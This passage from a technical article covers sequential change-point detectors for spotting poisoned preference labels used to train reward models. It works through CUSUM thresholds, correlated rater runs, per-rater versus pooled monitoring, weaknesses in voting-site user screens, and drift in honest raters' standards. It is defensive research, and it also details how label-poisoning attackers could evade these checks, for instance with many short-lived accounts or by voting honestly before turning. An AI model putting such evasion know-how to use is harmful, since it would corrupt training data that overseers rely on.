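*Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) treats a range of baselines as acceptable. If the company wants the longest possible worst-case run length before a false alarm, the best detector is a CUSUM tuned to the end of the range nearest the attack. For baselines from 69% to 71%, this means comparing 69% with 68%. Detecting a fall to 68% then takes about 10,100 labels, of which 505 are poisoned, just over the budget. Mei also reverses the usual problem by fixing the tolerable delay and making false alarms as rare as possible for each acceptable baseline, which suits a company that already has a budget of poisoned labels.

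A detector can also work without being given a baseline mismatch rate. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, split the stream at every possible onset and compare the two parts with Fisher's exact test. Given the total number of mismatches, the test calculates the probability that so few would fall in the earlier part by chance, which doesn't depend on the true mismatch rate. They simulated a million streams to find thresholds for an average run length of 500, and the detector's actual average was 509 at a mismatch rate of 30%.

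They report delays comparable to those of a CUSUM that is given both rates. But the earlier part of the stream still has to serve as the baseline, so an attack that begins soon after monitoring starts is hard to detect. The published thresholds come from streams of 2,000 observations, which are far too short for the thresholds to apply to the stream in the worked example.

In *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026) found that a CUSUM on wireless data alarmed too often when its reference came from a finite sample, so they confirm each alarm with a second test that compares counts from the training period with recent counts. But a second test can't make up for an imprecise baseline. With a baseline of 2,000 labels, a real two-point fall across 4,000 new labels is only 1.6 standard errors, which is too little to confirm an alarm.

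### Runs of labels from the same rater

Annotators usually work through many pairs in a sitting. Some agree with the reward model more often than others, so labels come in runs with higher or lower agreement. Suppose each run has 50 labels and any two labels in it have a correlation of 0.05. This small correlation means that individual raters' agreement rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of about 10 points, which seems quite plausible.

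For runs of length $L$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is larger than for independent labels by a factor of

$$1 + (L-1)\rho = 1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$$

The average evidence per label stays the same, so $\omega$ falls from 1 to 0.29. With the threshold still at 4.59, the average run length drops from 100,000 labels to about 5,400, and the company gets a false alarm roughly every 13 hours.

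E-detectors have this problem too, because after several mismatches from one rater, the next label has a less than 70% chance of matching, which breaks the condition their guarantee depends on. Correlation also makes the baseline less precise. A sample of 2,000 labels from 40 such runs has a standard error of 1.9 points, which is almost as large as the fall the detector is meant to find.

The simplest remedy is to divide each label's evidence by 3.45 and recalculate the threshold, which is equivalent to keeping the old evidence and raising the threshold from 4.59 to 11.9. This restores the average run length of 100,000, but the delay in detecting the fall to 68% rises to about 9,100 labels. About 455 poisoned labels arrive in that time, barely within the budget of 500.

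The company can also score labels in blocks, by waiting until a rater's run is complete and treating the number of matches in it as one observation. It can measure the variance of that number from past runs. Waiting adds at most one run to the delay. Mahmood and colleagues also score their wireless data in blocks, adding one if a block suggests a change and subtracting one if it doesn't, so that no single block has too much influence. The usual formulas for CUSUM's run length don't apply to these counts, so Mahmood and colleagues fix the threshold in advance and test how sensitive the results are to it.

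Either method needs a good estimate of the inflation. The company can divide the variance of past block totals by the variance expected from independent labels, and lengthen the blocks until the ratio stops rising. In the example, blocks of ten labels from within a run would give an inflation of only 1.45, while blocks of 50 that line up with the runs would give the full 3.45. The daily agreement rate would have a standard deviation of 0.85 points instead of 0.46, a difference that should be visible on an ordinary dashboard.

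Shuffling the labels within each day mostly hides the problem rather than solving it. CUSUM adds up evidence over thousands of labels, so a rater's 50 labels still arrive in the same stretch and push the total in the same direction. Using more raters does help. If each person supplied runs of ten labels instead of 50, the inflation would be 1.45 and the delay about 5,000 labels.

### Easy and hard comparisons

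Suppose again that people choose the favourite on 85% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. If the share of easy pairs drops from 50% to 40%, the agreement rate falls from 70% to 67% without any attack, and the CUSUM tuned for 68% raises a false alarm after about 2,200 labels. Rescaling the evidence won't prevent this, because the baseline agreement rate has changed.

Surgeons face a similar problem, since a hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths even if the surgery is just as good. The risk-adjusted CUSUM, which Stefan Steiner and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares each outcome with that patient's own predicted risk. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability of an event and the detector looks for odds that have changed by a factor $\delta$, the evidence is

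$$z_t = \begin{cases} \ln \dfrac{\delta}{1 - p_t + \delta p_t} & \text{if the event happens} \\[2ex] \ln \dfrac{1}{1 - p_t + \delta p_t} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

*Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports simulations with a nominal average run length of 400. The ordinary CUSUM's actual average ranged from about 267 to 443, depending on how the cases varied, while the risk-adjusted version's stayed close to 400.

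The same idea works for preference labels, with the reward model's probability in place of a patient's risk. If an attacker flips 5% of labels at random, the chance of a match falls from 85% to 81.5% on easy pairs and from 55% to 54.5% on hard ones. Scoring each label by its own before-and-after probabilities cuts the delay in the example from 3,830 labels with the plain CUSUM to about 1,900. The gain comes from the easy pairs, which provide almost all the evidence.

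Even with adjustment, a fixed threshold isn't correct for every mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios for a set of heart-surgery data and found fewer false alarms when patients' average risk was higher. In the example, a threshold that gives an average run length of 100,000 when half the pairs are easy gives about 124,000 when 40% are easy and 84,000 when 60% are. This error is tolerable for most purposes, but changing the threshold with the mix can remove it.

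### The calibration CUSUM

In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) generalise the risk-adjusted CUSUM and add such a moving threshold. Predictions are calibrated if events with a predicted probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The detector is designed to detect when predictions stop being calibrated. It needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so a company can use it without access to the reward model's internals.

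The method describes a loss of calibration with two numbers, a shift $\delta$ and a scale $\kappa$:

$$g(p) = \frac{\delta\, p^{\kappa}}{\delta\, p^{\kappa} + (1-p)^{\kappa}}$$

On the log-odds scale, this multiplies the prediction by $\kappa$ and then adds $\ln\delta$. If both numbers are one, nothing changes. A $\kappa$ below one means that the predictions are too extreme and the true probabilities lie closer to one half. For an outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the evidence is the log of the likelihood ratio:

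$$W_t = y_t \ln\frac{g(p_t)}{p_t} + (1-y_t)\ln\frac{1-g(p_t)}{1-p_t}$$

The detector adds this up like an ordinary CUSUM, and setting $\kappa = 1$ gives Steiner's formula. If several outcomes arrive together, it adds their evidence before updating the sum. Franck and colleagues describe four standard versions, "shift up", "shift down", "scale up" and "scale down", each of which tests for a change in one number in one direction.

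The predictions have to be calibrated before monitoring starts, but raw scores from neural networks often aren't calibrated. Franck and colleagues fit $\delta$ and $\kappa$ to known outcomes and use the formula to correct the scores. For an image classifier they obtained $\delta = 0.89$ and $\kappa = 0.17$, which turns a raw confidence of 99% into a probability of 66%. A reward model may need a similar correction, fitted on clean labels that it didn't train on.

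**The moving limit.** The detector finds its alarm limit by simulation as the predictions arrive:

1. It draws several thousand imaginary outcomes for the current predictions, assuming that these are calibrated.
2. It adds the resulting evidence to simulated sums that survived the previous step, restarting at zero where necessary.
3. It sets the limit so that a share $\alpha$ of the simulated sums lies above it, and raises an alarm if the real sum does too.
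4. It discards the simulated sums above the limit and draws from the rest for the next step.

If there has been no alarm so far, the chance of a false one at each step is therefore about $\alpha$, whatever the mix of predictions. The average run length is then about $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the nominal average is 200 time points, and Franck and colleagues measured averages of 205 to 234 for calibrated predictions. They attribute the gap to the binary outcomes, which limit the sum to certain values.

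When the log-odds were shifted or scaled, the average detection delay was about 14 to 43 time points, or 28 to 43 with a single outcome per time point. These were large changes, with $\delta$ or $\kappa$ equal to one half or two, and the detector was always set to detect exactly the change that occurred. It would take longer to detect small or unexpected changes.

Their case study used CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small pictures, and a neural network that classified them as vehicles or animals. In one version, the network trained on every type of object. After recalibration on 2,500 pictures, the detector monitored 7,500 more without raising an alarm. In the other version, birds and planes were missing from training, recalibration and the first 3,500 monitored pictures, but made up half of the pictures from number 3,501 onwards. The detector raised an alarm at picture 3,533.

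That is fast, but half the stream changed at once, and the paper predicts longer delays when new types appear only occasionally. Of the four versions, only "shift up" and "scale down" detected the birds and planes.

Random label flips fit the "scale down" version. They turn a probability $p$ into $p - \varepsilon(2p-1)$, which is closer to one half, by the same formula as for the agreement rate. If the company shows the answers in random order and records whether each rater chose the first one, flips leave the overall share who did at 50%, so a detector that looks only for a shift may miss them. But flips make confident predictions fail too often, both when they favor the first answer and when they favor the second.

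| Predicted probability | After 5% random flips | With $\kappa = 1/2$ | Evidence from a match at $\kappa = 1/2$ | Evidence from a mismatch at $\kappa = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54.5% | 52.5% | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 70% | 68.0% | 60.4% | −0.15 | +0.28 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 81.3% | −0.16 | +1.32 |

However, the case study's value of $\kappa = 1/2$ is much too strong for a 5% attack. On pairs with a 70% favourite, it corresponds to flipping about 24% of labels. With only 5% flipped, these pairs add an average of −0.011 per label to the evidence, so they lower the sum even during the attack. A $\kappa$ between 0.77 and 0.90 would match the flips in the table. The company could also replace $g(p)$ with $p - \varepsilon(2p-1)$, which describes random flips exactly.

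The simulation also needs adjusting. If the detector updates after each label, an average run length of 100,000 labels requires $\alpha = 0.00001$. Franck and colleagues used this value in the case study with 100,000 simulated sums, so the limit depended on roughly the largest one. Updating after every 100 labels would allow $\alpha = 0.001$. About 100 simulated sums would then be above the limit, and detection would take at most 99 labels longer.

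Franck and colleagues tested the calibration CUSUM on simulated outcomes and pictures, not on preference data. The method handles changes in difficulty only if the reward model estimates difficulty correctly, and its control limits still assume independent labels. Runs of correlated labels from one rater would make it alarm too often, as they do with an ordinary CUSUM.

### Testing the threshold on recorded labels

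Every formula here leaves something out, so the company should test the whole detector on its own past labels before relying on it. These labels should come from a period that staff have checked and believe to be free of poisoning. With 90 days of labels from the stream in the worked example, the company could use the first 30 to estimate the baseline, the correlation and the reward model's calibration, then test on the other 60. Testing on the labels used for estimation would make the baseline look more accurate than it is.

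The company replays the 60 days of clean labels through the detector in their original order and restarts it after each alarm. If the average run length is 100,000 labels, it should see about six false alarms. Because six is a small count, it would be compatible with a true average anywhere between about 46,000 and 270,000 labels.

Drawing whole days at random, with replacement, produces longer streams and a steadier estimate. Drawing individual labels would destroy the runs and changes in difficulty that the test should capture. Even drawing whole days can't reproduce conditions that never occurred in those 60 days. Shuffling the days also removes slow trends, so the replay in the original order is still worth doing.

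Lower thresholds help as well, because they produce more false alarms to count. If the labels fit the detector's assumptions, the logarithm of the average run length should rise by about one for each unit added to a high threshold. In the example with runs of 50, it would rise by only about 0.29. From a slope that low, the company can tell that raising the threshold slightly won't be enough.

The next test measures the detection delay by poisoning the replayed labels with flips at a known moment. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) provide a good model for the design in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then monitored the classifiers' confidence. Each test stream had 2,000 readings in batches of 20. The first 1,000 were clean, and the missing digit appeared in the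 rest.

They varied how it arrived. In some streams it suddenly made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the readings, in some it disappeared after 15 batches, and in others its share rose gradually. They ran each scenario 50 times for each of eight digits and recorded false alarms, missed changes and detection delays separately. The 25% step and the temporary 50% step were the easiest to miss, and gradual changes generally took longest to detect.

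The clean first half was needed to reveal the problem with the repeated significance tests that Li also found unreliable. These tests rarely missed a change, but one of them almost always raised an alarm before the change happened. A detector designed for repeated testing kept its false alarm rate close to the intended 5%, while another version of it reached about 10%.

For preference labels, the company can adapt this design as follows:

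1. Choose a random onset in a replayed stream, well after the start, and record it.
2. From the onset, flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. Repeat the test with shares such as 1%, 2% and 5%, and with ramps, bursts and trickles as well as steps.
3. Concentrate some of the attacks in a few accounts, since one person's poisoned labels may arrive in runs too.
4. Count an alarm before the onset as false and a stream without any alarm as a miss. Otherwise, record the delay.

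The poison fractions have to be much smaller than those Ackerman and colleagues used, and the streams much longer. For the fall to 68%, a stream that ended 1,000 labels after the poisoning began would usually end before the alarm went off. Lau, Tay and Veeravalli (2018), in *A Binning Approach to Quickest Change Detection with Unknown Post-Change Distribution*, ran a similar test on phone sensor data with 45 real switches from walking to another activity, learning the baseline from the first half of each walk. A company with too few recorded attacks for such a test has to create its own attacks.

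The variety of attacks matters more than the number of repetitions. For the fall to 68%, the delay has a standard deviation of about 2,200 labels, so 50 repetitions give the average delay to within about 300 labels. But averaging only over detected attacks can be misleading, because a detector that misses all the difficult ones will look fast.

Ackerman and colleagues avoid this by giving each stream a penalty: 1,000 points for a false alarm, 250 for a miss, and between 0 and 250 for a late detection, depending on how much contamination had got through. For poisoned feedback, the natural measure is the number of poisoned labels that arrive before the alarm, or all the poisoned labels in the stream if the alarm never sounds. If that number exceeds the budget in more than a few percent of the streams, the company needs a larger baseline, more raters or a more informative measurement. Lowering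 the threshold would also shorten the delay, but it would bring back the false alarms.

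## Watching one pooled stream or many separate ones

The detectors described so far combine all labels into one statistic. That suits an attack spread over the whole stream, but a bribed annotator controls only their own labels, and someone promoting a company cares about only one subject. Separate detectors for each rater or subject can find such attacks much sooner, but they create many more chances of a false alarm, and each detector has far fewer labels to work with.

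### One rater turns

Suppose 100 equally active raters supply the stream in the worked example, and one of them starts to reverse every label. That rater's agreement rate falls from 70% to 30%, but the pooled rate only falls to 69.6%. A CUSUM tuned to detect a drop of exactly this size takes about 27,700 labels to raise an alarm. By then, nearly three days have passed and about 277 poisoned labels have arrived.

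In the rater's own stream, a mismatch is evidence of the attack, and a match is equally strong evidence of honesty. The CUSUM therefore becomes a count that goes up by one for a mismatch and down by one for a match, but never below zero. If each of the 100 counts raised a false alarm every ten days, as the pooled detector does, the company would get ten a day. To keep the total at one every ten days, each count can raise a false alarm only once in 1,000 days, during which its rater produces 100,000 labels. A threshold of 12 is high enough to achieve this, and the count for the rater who turned reaches it after about 28 labels, in less than seven hours.

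A threshold of 7 would do if the company had only one rater to watch, so allowing for the other 99 costs about 12 labels. Dilution costs far more. If a share $s$ of the labels comes from the affected rater and that rater's agreement falls by $\Delta$, the pooled rate falls by $s\Delta$. Evidence grows roughly with the square of the fall, so for each label that arrives in the whole stream,

$$\text{pooled evidence} \approx \frac{s^2\Delta^2}{2a(1-a)}, \qquad \text{evidence in the rater's own stream} \approx \frac{s\,\Delta^2}{2a(1-a)}$$

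where $a$ is the normal agreement rate. The separate detector gathers evidence about $1/s$ times as fast, which is 100 times here, while its threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of detectors.

The same reasoning applies to subjects. In the earlier topic attack, 50 flattering votes a day join 100 honest ones about a company. The pooled detector needs about 31,000 labels to detect the attack, 155 of them poisoned. A detector for that subject alone, with its threshold raised to allow for 100 subjects, needs about 70 labels, about 24 of them poisoned, which arrive in half a day.

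Separate detectors work less well when raters differ. An honest person who matches the reward model only 55% of the time would set off the detector described above about once every 440 labels, which is more than once a week. The company can give that person their own baseline, but if they then reverse every label, their match rate falls only from 55% to 45%. Detecting this takes about 330 labels instead of 28.

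Separate detectors do even worse against a weak attack spread over all raters. If an attacker with access to the stored labels flips 5% of them at random, the pooled detector alarms after 3,830 labels, or nine hours. Each rater's own detector would need about as many labels from that one person, which takes 38 days. A few of the 100 detectors would alarm sooner by chance, but the company couldn't distinguish those alarms from the false ones it already gets every ten days.

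### A thousand accounts with five votes each

On a public website, an attacker can avoid building up a record by using new accounts. Suppose 100 new accounts appear each day for ten days, and each casts five votes against the reward model's favourite and never returns. These votes make up 5% of the stream. No account can reach the threshold count of 12 with five votes, so the separate detectors would miss them all. Lowering the threshold to five wouldn't help much, since an honest person has a 0.24% chance of five mismatches in a row. If honest accounts also cast five votes each, about five would set off an alarm every day.

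The pooled agreement rate falls to 66.5%, and a CUSUM tuned to detect that drop alarms after about 1,630 labels, 82 of them poisoned. Monitoring a group of similar accounts separately can catch the attack sooner. Suppose honest new accounts normally cast 1,000 votes a day. With the attacker's 500 added, agreement among new accounts falls from 70% to 47%. If the company divides its accounts into ten groups by age and raises each threshold to allow for running ten detectors, the detector for new accounts alarms in just over an hour, after about 70 of their votes, about 24 of them poisoned.

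The company could also count the new accounts that never match the favourite. Normally one would appear every two days, but now 100 appear each day. That increase is suspicious enough to act on, even though no single account is.

Grouping by network address or by subject works the same way, provided the attacker's votes are in one group. Since the company can't know which grouping will reveal the next attack, it has to divide its allowance of false alarms among several. An equal division is inefficient, because a higher threshold delays the pooled detector much more than one designed to detect a large fall. The company could give half the allowance to the pool and a sixth each to the raters, subjects and age groups. The pooled detector would then take 18% longer to detect a fall to 68%, and the detector for a rater who reverses everything would take 33 labels instead of 28.

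### Adding up the detectors

A company that runs a detector for each rater can also combine them into one alarm. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) describes the two usual methods. One raises an alarm when the largest detector statistic is high enough, and the other when the sum of all the statistics is. The maximum works well if very few streams change, while the sum works well only if many do.

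The count from the first example shows why the sum fails when only one rater starts giving poisoned labels. An honest rater's count averages 0.75, so 100 honest raters have a total of about 75, with a standard deviation of 11. A single rater's count of 12 doesn't stand out against that variation. Liu, Zhang and Mei shrink each statistic before adding it, for instance by subtracting a constant and ignoring any result below zero. If the company subtracts 5 from every count, the honest total drops to about 1, with a standard deviation below 2, and the rater at 12 still adds 7.

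Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, get a similar effect from a probability model. They suppose that each stream has a chance $p_0$ of being affected. If $\ell_n$ is the evidence in stream $n$ for a change since some candidate onset, the combined evidence is

$$\sum_n \ln\!\left(1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{\ell_n}\right)$$

A stream with strong evidence contributes about $\ell_n + \ln p_0$, and one with little or none contributes almost nothing. With $p_0 = 0.1$, this subtracts 2.3 from each large value. The simulation used 100 noisy streams, some of which rose by one standard deviation, and every method was set to give a false alarm about once in 5,000 readings. Delays are measured in readings per stream.

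| Streams affected, out of 100 | Maximum | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture with $p_0 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The mixture is best or nearly best in every row, even when the true share is far from the 10% it assumes. It looks like the safest of the three for a company that doesn't know how many raters an attacker controls. The simulated changes were large, though, and nobody seems to have run the comparison on preference labels.

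Part of the mixture's advantage comes from assuming that all affected streams change at the same moment, whereas a sum of separate CUSUMs lets each stream have its own onset. *Quickest Detection over Sensor Networks with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (Sargun and Koksal, 2020) uses one common onset to gain the same advantage. That is sensible when one person switches on a group of accounts together, but separate onsets may be worth keeping when someone bribes annotators one at a time.

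### Raising an alarm and naming a rater

Combining evidence across raters can show that something has changed without showing who is responsible, because evidence about other raters can't prove that a particular rater has started giving poisoned labels. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, simulated 50 streams, 25 of which changed slightly. The sum of CUSUMs raised an alarm after 8 readings, while methods that also identified changed streams took about 27.

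The number of streams matters even more here, since each stream identified could be a false accusation. Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran 100 detectors for 400 readings with no change in any stream. When the thresholds were not adjusted for the number of streams, at least one detector raised a false alarm in 97% of runs. Raising the thresholds a hundredfold cut this to 3%. But when ten streams did change, the detectors with raised thresholds took 104 readings to identify eight of them, compared with 61 for the unadjusted detectors.

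Their own method recovers about half of that loss. It gives each of $K$ raters an e-detector and names the top $r$ if the $r$-th largest value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strict the method is. One suspicious rater needs the full $K/\alpha$, but five who become suspicious together need only a fifth of that each. In the same simulation, this took 85 readings. The method allows raters' labels to depend on one another, as long as each e-detector remains valid given what everyone else has done.

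Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no detector with a finite average run length can guarantee that at most 5% of the raters it names are honest, whenever the company decides to act. Even without an attack, such a detector eventually raises an alarm, and everyone it names then is honest. Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the expected share of named raters who are honest to $\alpha$ times the expected length of monitoring. For a limit of 5% over ten days of the worked stream, or 1,000 labels per rater, $\alpha$ would be 0.00005. Catching the rater who reverses every label would then take about nine more labels than before.

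Suspending the named raters changes the problem again, because they supply no more labels. *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (Chen and Li, 2019) covers this case. Its procedure permanently switches off each stream it flags, and keeps as many normal streams running as possible while limiting the expected share of changed streams among those still running. It needs a prior estimate of when changes are likely, which a company with few recorded attacks would have to guess.

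Credit card fraud is a similar problem, with one stream per account. *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (2022) uses it as an example and advises against running an ordinary detector on each stream independently, since the decision about one account should also depend on the data from all the others.

### How voting sites screen their users

Public voting sites do check individual users, though by a different method. The screen that *Chatbot Arena* describes treats each internet address as a user and compares every vote with past votes on the same two models. Code a vote as 1 if it favours the second model in the pair and 0 if it favours the first. For a vote $v_i$, the p-value is

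$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{number of past votes that are at least } v_i}{1 + \text{number of past votes}}$$

If 19 of 99 past votes favoured the second model, another vote for it gets a p-value of 0.20. The screen then combines a user's first $j$ votes by Fisher's method:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

If the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, $M_j$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with $2j$ degrees of freedom. The screen checks $M_j$ at five random points between the 1st and the 100th vote, so that users can't plan around the checks. If $M_j$ is in the top $\alpha/5$ of that distribution at any of these points, the screen flags the user.

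The published formula would never flag an attacker promoting a model that always comes first in its pairs. A vote for the first model always gets a p-value of 1, because every past vote is at least 0, so the vote adds nothing to $M_j$. Votes for the second model add too little to reach the limit if the models are well matched. With no ties, each adds about 1.4, but the limit rises by at least 2 per vote. The screen mainly catches people who vote for unpopular models that come second.

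It also needs more votes than most people cast. By January 2024, the average user had cast fewer than three. Even if a check came right at a user's fifth vote, it would flag that user at $\alpha = 0.1$ only for choosing models that win less than about 12% of the time, so most of the thousand new accounts would pass.

The developers tested the method on 25 anomalous and 25 normal users. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it correctly flagged 13 anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user, for a true positive rate of 52% and a true negative rate of 96%. The paper reports a true negative rate of 60-70%, but that matches the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36, or 67%). The developers also tried versions based on e-values, the statistics behind e-detectors, but these had little power.

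SciArena, a site where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions, has adopted the same screen and counts public votes only from users who pass it (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SciArena*). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report no test of the screen on known bad users, but they reviewed 133 public votes by hand and judged 12 (9%) to be wrong, though these may be honest mistakes.

3D Arena, which compares AI-generated 3D objects, uses a simpler check, a binomial test of how often each user's votes match the community's consensus (Ebert, 2025). It flags users whose p-value is below 0.00001, and it flagged 31 of 8,096. The paper reports this as 99.75% "user authenticity", although 31 flagged users would leave 99.62%.

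Passing the test proves little about most of these users. If honest people match the consensus 70% of the time, a user who always votes against it must cast ten votes to reach that p-value. The median user had cast eight, so at least half of the users could not have been flagged however they voted.

### Why an honest rater who turns is caught late

All three sites test a user's whole record. Chatbot Arena's developers noticed that the anomalous users they missed misbehaved only some of the time. A rater who was honest for months and then began submitting poisoned labels is an extreme case, because their earlier honest votes keep counting in their favour.

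Suppose a user casts 50 honest votes on pairs where the second model wins 20% of the time, then starts voting for that model every time. By the 100th vote, $M_j$ is about 193, but the limit at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 243. The published screen makes no checks after that, so it would usually miss this user. Without the honest votes, it could have flagged the same behaviour after 15 votes. A CUSUM tuned for a fall in agreement from 80% to 20% would raise an alarm within eight votes of the change, because it restarts at zero.

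The binomial test has the same weakness. If a user's agreement falls from 70% to 30%, the test flags a new user after about 28 votes. With 100 earlier honest votes it takes about 67, and with 1,000 it takes about 170. The CUSUM with a threshold of 12 takes 28 at most, whatever the user did before.

Whole-record tests are still useful for catching someone who was dishonest from the first vote. A change detector with a personal baseline can't catch that person, since there is no change to find.

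### What a flag is worth

Nearly all the users flagged in Chatbot Arena's test were anomalous, but so were half of the users tested. If 100 of 10,000 users on a real site were dishonest, the screen would flag 52 of them at the measured rates, along with 396 of the 9,900 honest users. Only 12% of the flagged users would be dishonest.

Even that 12% is very uncertain. One false flag among 25 normal users is compatible with a true rate of 0.1% to 20%, so the share of flagged users who are dishonest could be anywhere from 3% to 84%. For at least half the flags to be right, the false-flag rate would have to be about 0.5% or less. Confirming that would take nearly 600 normal users with no false flags.

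3D Arena's strict limit largely avoids this problem. Among 8,096 honest users with typical tastes, chance alone would produce about 0.08 flags, so nearly all of the 31 flagged users do vote differently from the community. But they may have good reasons for doing so. Ebert found that voters prefer bright, textured objects, while professionals need clean geometry that they can animate. An animator who consistently votes for clean geometry could be mistaken for a fraud.

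Text has the same difficulty. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* asked four careful students with unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and style. Their agreement never exceeded a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper suggests comparing the overall model rankings implied by each user's votes, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. That could work for paid annotators with hundreds of labels each, but visitors who vote three times provide too little data to infer a ranking.

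## When the baseline itself moves

Every detector so far compares new labels with a baseline the company measured earlier. But honest labels also change over weeks and months, and an alarm shows only that a rate has changed, not why. On Chatbot Arena, honest voters changed their standards fast enough to make a detector for two-point shifts useless within about three weeks.

### Why honest labels change

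As a model improves, its answers become harder to tell apart. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using answers from steadily better versions of the model. Over time, annotators rated many more pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" and fewer "significantly better". In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.85 between two answers gives the better one a 70% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 0.75 gives it 68%. So a slight narrowing of the typical gap can lower the agreement rate as much as flipping 5% of labels at random.

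The raters and their tasks changed too. Meta kept adding annotators and deliberately collected more long conversations. For Llama 3, it made the prompts more complex after each round of training to target the model's weak areas (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Instructions can also change. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines as steady as they could, but revised them after one version of Meta's chat characters began to overuse emojis. A monitor that tracked how often the answer with more emojis won could have raised an alarm at that point, even though no attacker was involved.

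On public sites, the mix of prompts depends on who uses them. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Russian prompts on Chatbot Arena grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts rose from between 5% and 7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The shares of maths and coding prompts also grew.

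Results from Nie and colleagues also suggest how much these changes affect a frozen reward model. One of their models, trained on data up to September 2024, matched 72.5% of the labels on finished conversations in its latest training batch, but only 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% in the next three batches. Much of the first drop may have occurred because the model had trained on the September batch, so a company should measure its baseline on labels collected after training ended. Even then, the later figures vary by 1.7 points, nearly as much as the fall to 68% that the detector is meant to catch.

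### Voters who became harder to please

The best evidence that raters' standards change comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Chen, Zheng and Zhu. People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and the three researchers wanted to find out whether the model or the raters had changed. They analysed 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases that the vendor promises not to alter or models with published weights.

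When each of the 2,231 pairs was compared only with itself over time, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

As "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month in 2024, votes for one answer or the other fell, while ties barely changed. Among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

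A change in who votes can't explain the whole rise, because individual voters also changed over time. Among 24,508 network addresses with votes spanning at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. For votes from the same address on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the estimated rise was 2.30 points a month, though this is based on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. For each month later that they joined, their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

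Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise either. Adjusting for language, code, maths and seven measures of difficulty lowered the estimate only to 1.63. Across 28 versions of the analysis, it ranged from 0.97 to 2.61. But the records contain no prompt text, so an unmeasured change in what people asked could still account for part of the rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also can't tell whether people raised their standards or read more closely and so found more flaws in the same answer.

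Their explanation is that people judge a chatbot against the best ones they know, and the best ones kept improving. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site at the start and 20.6% at the end, counting votes on new models. Better answers and higher standards roughly cancelled out. A company that watched only the pooled share could mistake this balance for a stable baseline, then see the share rise as soon as its model stopped improving.

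### What drift does to a fixed baseline

Suppose the stream in the worked example offers a "both are bad" button, and honest voters use it 17.1% of the time. A CUSUM tuned to detect a rise to 19.1% needs a threshold of about 4.9 to average 100,000 labels between false alarms, and it detects a sudden two-point rise after about 2,900 labels. Its sum tends to fall while the button's share of votes is below about 18.1%, halfway between the two rates, and to rise when the share is higher. If honest voters' use of the button drifts up by 1.71 points a month, it passes 18.1% after about 18 days.

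| Days since the company set the baseline | Honest share of "both are bad" | Average labels between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 100,000 |
| 9 | 17.6% | 25,000 |
| 18 | 18.1% | 9,000 |
| 36 | 19.1% | 2,900 |

Over the first 18 days, the company should expect about nine false alarms instead of two. After that, raising the threshold only delays the next false alarm, because the sum now rises on average even without an attack. The drift also violates the condition that an e-detector's guarantee depends on.

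Drift in the other direction is harder to notice and more dangerous, because it can delay detection of an attack. If honest voters became more lenient and the share fell by one point, an attack that added two points would raise it only to the halfway mark, and detection would take about 9,000 labels instead of 2,900.

### A baseline that follows the stream

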